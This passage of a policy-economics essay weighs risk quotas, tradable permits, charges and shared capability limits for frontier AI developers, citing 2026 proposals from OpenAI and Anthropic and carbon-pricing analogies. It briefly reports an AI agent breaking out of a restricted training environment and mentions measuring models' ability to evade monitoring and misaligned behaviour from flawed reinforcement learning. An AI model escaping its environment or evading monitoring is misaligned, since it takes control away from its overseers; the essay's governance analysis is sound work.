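A company also needs to know a great deal about its competitor to apply such a clause correctly, and companies struggle to assess even their own systems. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet established whether the model needed them. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

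The brief shows what the policies permitted but not how often companies have used that permission. It is therefore evidence that developers respond to one another as the common-pool model assumes, but it does not measure how much faster they take risks as a result.

### Shared limits proposed in late 2026

By late 2026, leaders of two of the main developers were asking for common limits. In a September essay, published three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed.

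OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI wants developers to share the same rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. In September, the company had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment, and it said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

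On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

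In the example with five developers, a six-week halt by one of them would save about 0.035 percentage points of the allowance, and its rivals would eventually use four fifths of that. The halt is worth more if the developer uses the time to reduce k, its risk per unit of progress, because its rivals cannot use up that improvement.

A common threshold removes part of the reason to race, because a developer that waits there knows the others have to wait too. But like other limits on single systems, Altman and Brockman's thresholds would not cap total risk, since five companies at the same threshold could together take five times the risk of one. Constantin also notes that their proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until companies know these details, they may have a reason to hurry past the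 point where they expect the first threshold to be.

### What the limits would measure

OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI methods draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's scores as a first step, although doing so lets competitors see where the company stands.

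Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He mainly objected that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards train the model to solve problems and write code.

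The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining score, but rated 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but rated lower on that scale, at 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

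Kaplan also warned that companies could make their scores look worse without making their models weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has found evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

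Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same gap in OpenAI's data, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being almost three years apart. He adds that scores from different developers are hard to compare because they depend on training data and on how each model divides text into pieces. He still considers perplexity useful, especially for tracking one company's models over time.

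In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates from freely downloadable models that abilities at a given perplexity have grown about half as fast as abilities at the frontier. If this also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would halve yearly risk only if k stayed the same. If the shift to reinforcement learning doubled k, yearly risk would not fall.

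Limits on computing power have similar gaps. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. A rule that applied only above that level would not have covered them. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that some training methods produce more capability than others from the same computing power, and that reasoning training is the most important example.

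Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider a limit on the total computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable. The simplest definition would count everything the company does. They prefer to exempt some safety and product work so that companies can continue it, but companies would then try to relabel their research as exempt. Westover and Sheffield therefore count doubtful cases as capabilities work. This is sensible for slowing progress, but the limit measures computing rather than risk, so a dangerous experiment would use up as much of it as a harmless one of the same size.

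### Dividing, pricing or centralising the risk

A government that wants to stop the race has several options, and each requires different measurements and powers.

| Remedy | What officials must measure | What they must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Each developer's total risk | A full stop when a developer has used its quota |
| Tradable permits | Each developer's total risk and current holding | The same stop, and checks on buyers |
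| Charge on risk | Each project's risk, and the scarcity rent | Payment before the project begins |
| Single authority | The total risk of its own programme | A ban on risky work by anyone else |

Quotas turn the common pool into private property. If each of the five developers receives 2 of the 10 percentage points, no developer can spend what another saves. Each then starts at 0.06 per cent a year, and their total returns to the planner's 0.30. Sinn (1984), in *Common Property Resources, Storage Facilities and Ownership Structures*, states the general principle that competing owners deplete a resource efficiently if property rights are well defined and the owners predict future prices correctly.

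The quotas have to be secure, because developers who suspect that officials will take back unused risk to make room for a sixth company will again rush to use it up. Quotas also don't make developers more patient, so five companies that discount the future at 10 per cent would still take a combined risk of 1 per cent in the first year. When two companies' escaped models make each other more dangerous, officials have no obvious way to decide whose quota should cover the extra risk.

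Trading would let a company with a valuable project buy risk permits from one with a less valuable project. In the earlier example, moving a unit from a project worth $80 billion per unit to one worth $150 billion adds $70 billion. But a company that hoped to win the race could also buy permits to keep its rivals from working, so officials would probably have to limit how many one company may hold. They would also have to vet buyers, a task *Risk contracts* left to the sellers.

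A charge on risk keeps the allowance shared but makes developers pay for what they take from others. In the logarithmic example with five developers, a charge equal to four fifths of the scarcity rent restores the planner's pace exactly, because each developer already takes the remaining fifth into account. At a rent of $100 billion for each one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe, the charge would be $80 billion. Officials would have to collect it in advance, since nobody could pay after a catastrophe, and increase it as the allowance shrank.

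A single authority that carried out all risky development itself would not have to divide the allowance among companies, but it would still have to estimate its own risk and make sure nobody else was taking any. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might not work. The single authority would allow some development, but it would need much of the same surveillance to detect secret projects. A country that controlled the authority might also accept more risk than humanity should, as Binder's model of self-interested actors implies.

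## Whether the total should be fixed or the risk should be priced

A fixed allowance may be unnecessary. If developers had to pay the full expected cost of any catastrophe they might cause, they would take only the risks whose benefits exceeded that cost. Those risks would add up to the right total, and a lower limit would only block worthwhile projects.

The online critic of the 2016 scheme for tradeable risk permits argued that weighing benefits against costs already gives the right answer, so anyone more or less cautious than that is making a mistake. The critic also asked where the initial permits, a probability of 10^−15 for each person, had come from. If somebody had chosen that number by comparing costs and benefits, people could make the same comparison for each decision directly. The critic also saw no reason to count past risks against later ones, because a person who survives a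 gamble has a whole future again.

The scheme's author replied that the calculation fails when many people make it separately. Each might find it reasonable to take a one-in-a-thousand risk of destroying the world for a huge personal gain. If 700 people each took that risk, a catastrophe would be more likely than not.

A government could address that problem without a limit by charging each person for the danger they create for everyone else. The choice is therefore between a limit and a charge, and governments have already faced it with carbon dioxide.

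### Two prices for carbon

Economists usually recommend a carbon price equal to the damage that one more tonne of emissions will do. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, noted that pollution charges of this kind had rarely proved feasible. *Carbon pricing under uncertainty* adds that estimates of climate damage and views on the discount rate vary widely, so it is unsurprising that negotiators chose a temperature limit instead. Peak warming depends mainly on total emissions, so a temperature limit implies a carbon budget, a fixed amount of carbon dioxide that the world may still emit.

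The size of the budget depends on how much risk governments accept. Van der Ploeg (2018), in *The safe carbon budget*, calculates that the world could emit 1,228 billion tonnes from 2015 and still have a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, but only 766 billion for a 99 per cent chance. The discount rate affects how quickly the world should use these totals, but not their size.

Damage from warming is roughly proportional to the size of the economy, so a carbon price based on damage rises about as fast as output. Under a fixed carbon budget, the price rises at the interest rate, according to Hotelling's rule. On van der Ploeg's assumptions, the damage-based price grows by 2 per cent a year and the budget-based price by 4.4 per cent. A government that cares about both the damage and the limit should charge the sum of the two prices. The two-part price of AI risk has the same structure,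 with the value of survival in place of climate damage.

The growth rate matters for early action because a price that rises quickly can start low and delay more of the effort. Van der Ploeg finds that if a government enforced its temperature limit by inflating its damage estimates, the price would start higher and rise more slowly. In *On Current and Future Carbon Prices in a Risky World*, Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen also find that adding damages to a temperature limit raises the price and slows its growth.

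In *Cumulative carbon emissions and economic policy*, Dietz and Venmans (2017) obtain Hotelling's simple rule when the only aim is to minimise the cost of cutting emissions. When they include damages, in the 2019 version, the best carbon price starts relatively high and grows relatively fast. They argue that earlier models greatly overestimated the delay between emissions and warming. Cutting emissions therefore prevents damage almost at once, which strengthens the case for large early cuts.

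Political delay can make the price rise faster than Hotelling's rule allows. Gollier (2024), in *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle*, examined 767 sets of model results from the database behind the UN climate panel's fifth report. On average, the carbon price rose by 7 per cent a year between 2020 and 2050, or about eightfold, while a damage-based price published by the US government rose by 1.65 per cent a year, from $42 to $69 a tonne.

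Gollier calls the 7 per cent figure a puzzle because the world could meet the same budget at a lower cost by cutting more now and less later. Uncertainty explains part of it. Cutting emissions tends to be most expensive in futures where people are rich, and an investment that pays off mainly in those futures must offer a higher return. But this justifies growth of only about 3.5 per cent a year. He attributes the rest to emission targets that the panel fixed in advance, because high early prices were politically unacceptable. Letting AI developers take large risks now on the promise of very strict limits later would have the same fault.

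### The two prices applied to AI

The next table is an illustration that uses the earlier example in which survival is worth 33 years of wellbeing. The discount rate is 3 per cent and benefits are logarithmic. Prices are in years of wellbeing per unit of cumulative hazard.

| Policy | Price at start | Price in year 50 | Risk in first year | Risk in year 50 | Cumulative hazard after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
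| Charge for the danger only | 33 | 33 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30 |
| Limit of 0.10 only | 33 | 149 | 0.30% | 0.07% | 0.095 |
| Both | 52 | 121 | 0.19% | 0.08% | 0.092 |

The first two policies start at the same price only by coincidence. A charge for the danger alone lets society take three times the allowance within a century. Its defenders would reply that the benefits are worth the extra risk, since developers have paid for all of it. To keep total risk within 0.10 for a century with a constant charge, officials would have to set the charge at 100. The first year's risk would then be 0.10 per cent, about half what the best plan under the limit allows.

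All these prices would also rise in dollars as people got richer, and the charge for the danger might rise faster than output. In Jones's earlier stopping model, with γ = 2, doubling income multiplies the dollar value of a year of life by 4.3. A damage-based price on AI risk could therefore grow about twice as fast as the economy, unlike a damage-based price on carbon.

### Weitzman's test

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) asks whether officials should set a price or a quantity when they are unsure what a policy will cost. The two give the same result under full information, but under uncertainty a price lets firms adjust to the true cost and leaves the total uncertain, while a quantity fixes the total whatever it costs. The paper shows that a quantity is better only if the policy's benefits are more sharply curved than its costs. For AI, the benefit of restraint is the danger avoided,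 and the cost is the progress given up.

Suppose a unit of risk is still a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe, and officials expect the best total for this year to be 10 units. At that level, one more unit does $100 billion of harm and brings $100 billion of progress. Each further unit brings $5 billion less progress than the one before, but the whole curve may be $25 billion higher or lower than expected. Under a charge of $100 billion per unit, developers take 15 units if the curve is high and 5 if it is low. Under a quota, they take 10 in both cases. The table gives the average loss compared with a planner who knows the true curve.

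| Harm from each further unit of risk | Loss under a charge | Loss under a quota |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $100 billion | none | $63 billion |
| Rises by $5 billion per unit | $31 billion | $31 billion |
| Rises by $15 billion per unit | $141 billion | $16 billion |

On the simplest view of catastrophe, a second one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction is as bad as the first, so expected harm rises in proportion to the total risk while that total is small. The first row therefore applies, and a charge is better than a fixed total.

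In practice, however, officials would regulate something they can measure, such as computing power or capability. If danger rises steeply with capability, as in Gan's scenario, they should limit capability even if they would prefer to price risk itself.

A limit could also work better than a charge if AI removes the bottlenecks that cause diminishing returns to progress. A charge slightly too low would then lead developers to take as much risk as they could manage, and one slightly too high would stop them altogether. Weitzman notes that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can.

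Two further results in his paper apply to AI. The case for a fixed total is stronger if restraint is most expensive when it is most valuable, as it would be if the most profitable systems were also the most dangerous. Pricing gains an advantage when many independent firms have different costs, because the firms that can reduce risk most cheaply then make most of the reductions. This advantage is probably small in AI, which has only a few leading developers using similar methods.

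### What a unit of risk would cost

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value US agencies place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than GDP per person, which is $85,000.

Counting only the 330 million Americans, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction is valued at $330 billion. The earlier project, with a benefit of $300 billion and a risk of two units, would fail badly because its risk is valued at $660 billion. Using the whole allowance of 0.10 would be worthwhile only if AI brought each American about $1 million in benefits, or twelve years of GDP per person. Even that may be too low, since agencies base their figure on small risks and people would probably demand more to accept a large one.

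Jones uses the value of life to ask how much society should spend on making AI safer. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years and then face a single risk of extinction. Without any spending, the risk is 1 per cent. Money can remove at most half of it, and each full year of GDP spent on safety halves what remains of the removable part. People value their own remaining lives but not future generations. The best plan sets

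spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

where effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from 1 per cent more spending, and the value of life is in years of consumption.

In Jones's baseline, society spends 15.8 per cent of GDP a year and lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mainly where the risk was low or hard to reduce. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

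These figures appear too high. In the baseline, ten years of spending costs 1.6 years of income and removes a risk worth only about 0.4 years of income at Jones's value of life. The model compares the safety gained from ten years of spending with the consumption lost in only one of those years. The last column below counts the loss in all ten years. It is an unpublished recalculation of the March 2025 version.

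| Assumption changed | Share of GDP in Jones's results | Share if the loss counts for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0% |
| Value of life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 4.9% |

In the recalculated baseline, even the first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety. The simulations have the same problem, so their average of 8.1 per cent is not reliable either. Larger risks still justify heavy spending: in the recalculated model, a risk of 5 per cent justifies spending about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

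The answer then depends on how much safety the first dollars can buy. Jones says the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford GSB, 2026). That could be true even after the correction, because his baseline assumes that safety is very expensive.

### An ordinary cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think the first measures are much cheaper. Their $400 billion programme covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and they expect it to reduce risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. In Jones's baseline, the same money would cut AI risk by about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much.

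They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, or at least five ninths of humanity. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves an average of at least 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting the benefit at 7 per cent for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About four fifths of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the programme's benefits exceed its cost even if future people are given no weight.

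If the programme reduces the risk by 0.5 points, its benefits are more than 20 times its cost, using the department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent. The weakness is the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend 0.1 points as a low bar that seems plausible to them, but they have no direct evidence for it. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the programme's costs would exceed its benefits under their most cautious assumptions.

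They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that treats the loss of all possible future generations as an overwhelming moral loss, and that it could keep public support. They oppose the second policy because it would demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it.

### Consent, future people and biased estimates

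Cost-benefit analysis measures what people would pay to avoid a danger, not whether they have agreed to face it. Under a charge, a rich enough company could pay $330 billion and go ahead against the wishes of the people it endangered, and the money could not compensate any of them who died.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. But individual consent cannot work for a whole society, because no large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto, and without a veto some people would face dangers they had refused. Häggström therefore calls for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

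A fixed total suits such a vote because voters can see how much danger they are accepting, which they can't with a charge. In the table of AI policies above, the charge led to a cumulative hazard of 0.30 after a century, which nobody could have guessed from the price. Consent is also a reason to reject the critic's proposal to forget past risks after each lucky escape, because people who agreed to a total risk of 10 per cent did not agree to another 10 per cent every time the world survived. However, voters in one country still cannot consent for everyone else.

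Duties to future people are another reason for a limit. Cost-benefit analysis usually counts future generations only as much as people today care about them, and then discounts their interests. A government can instead set a total that does not depend on the discount rate, as with a carbon budget. But this argument doesn't support any particular total. An allowance of 0.10 still lets the present generation run a 9.5 per cent risk that future people will never live, and a strict duty to them might permit far less.

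A limit can also contain the effects of biased estimates. Shulman and Thornley point out that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a system. Suppose a system is too dangerous to be worth launching, and each of five developers has a one in four chance of wrongly judging it safe enough. If their errors are independent, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one will launch it.

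Neither policy works well if officials rely on the developers' own figures, but a limit at least caps the total risk. If every estimate is three times too low, a limit of 0.10 allows a true total of 0.30. In the earlier example, a charge for the danger alone would allow 0.45 after 50 years and 0.90 after a century, and the total would keep growing.

Charging developers after an accident would remove the need to estimate risk in advance. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI favours legal liability over a tax because the risk added by each of a laboratory's actions is much harder to see than carbon emissions. A catastrophe could cost more than any one company can pay, so an article in Lawfare proposes making leading AI companies jointly liable for the excess, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. Neither form of liability could make anyone pay for extinction, though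 either could help with disasters that courts and companies survive.

### The case against a fixed number

Any particular total is hard to justify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He puts his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who discusses the idea, declines to give a number but says that his is far below the current risk, which he thinks is at least 10 per cent. A price also depends on moral judgments, such as how much future people count, but economists can estimate part of it from what people pay for safer cars or the extra wages they accept for dangerous jobs. They have no comparable evidence for a total.

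A fixed total can also look more exact than it is. The remaining balance might be stated as 0.025, but expert estimates of AI risk differ more than a hundredfold. A charge on risk is no more precise, because it relies on the same estimates and multiplies them by an uncertain value of survival. But errors in a charge have more gradual effects. They make each project somewhat too cheap or too expensive, while an error in the remaining balance can stop all risky development years too early or too late.

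The greatest practical danger is that developers treat the limit as an entitlement. Häggström warns that if a 2 per cent risk of extinction were acceptable for one AI model, developers could claim the same for every later model. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. A limit on the total prevents this accumulation, but companies may still assume they have a right to use whatever remains.

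Suppose a company has spare quota and a project that would earn $10 billion at a risk of one unit. The company would go ahead under a limit alone, even though the risk to Americans is valued at $330 billion. A charge for that risk would stop the project however much quota the company had left. With both policies, the limit would restrain developers only if officials had set the charge too low, or if AI's benefits justified more risk than voters had agreed to accept.
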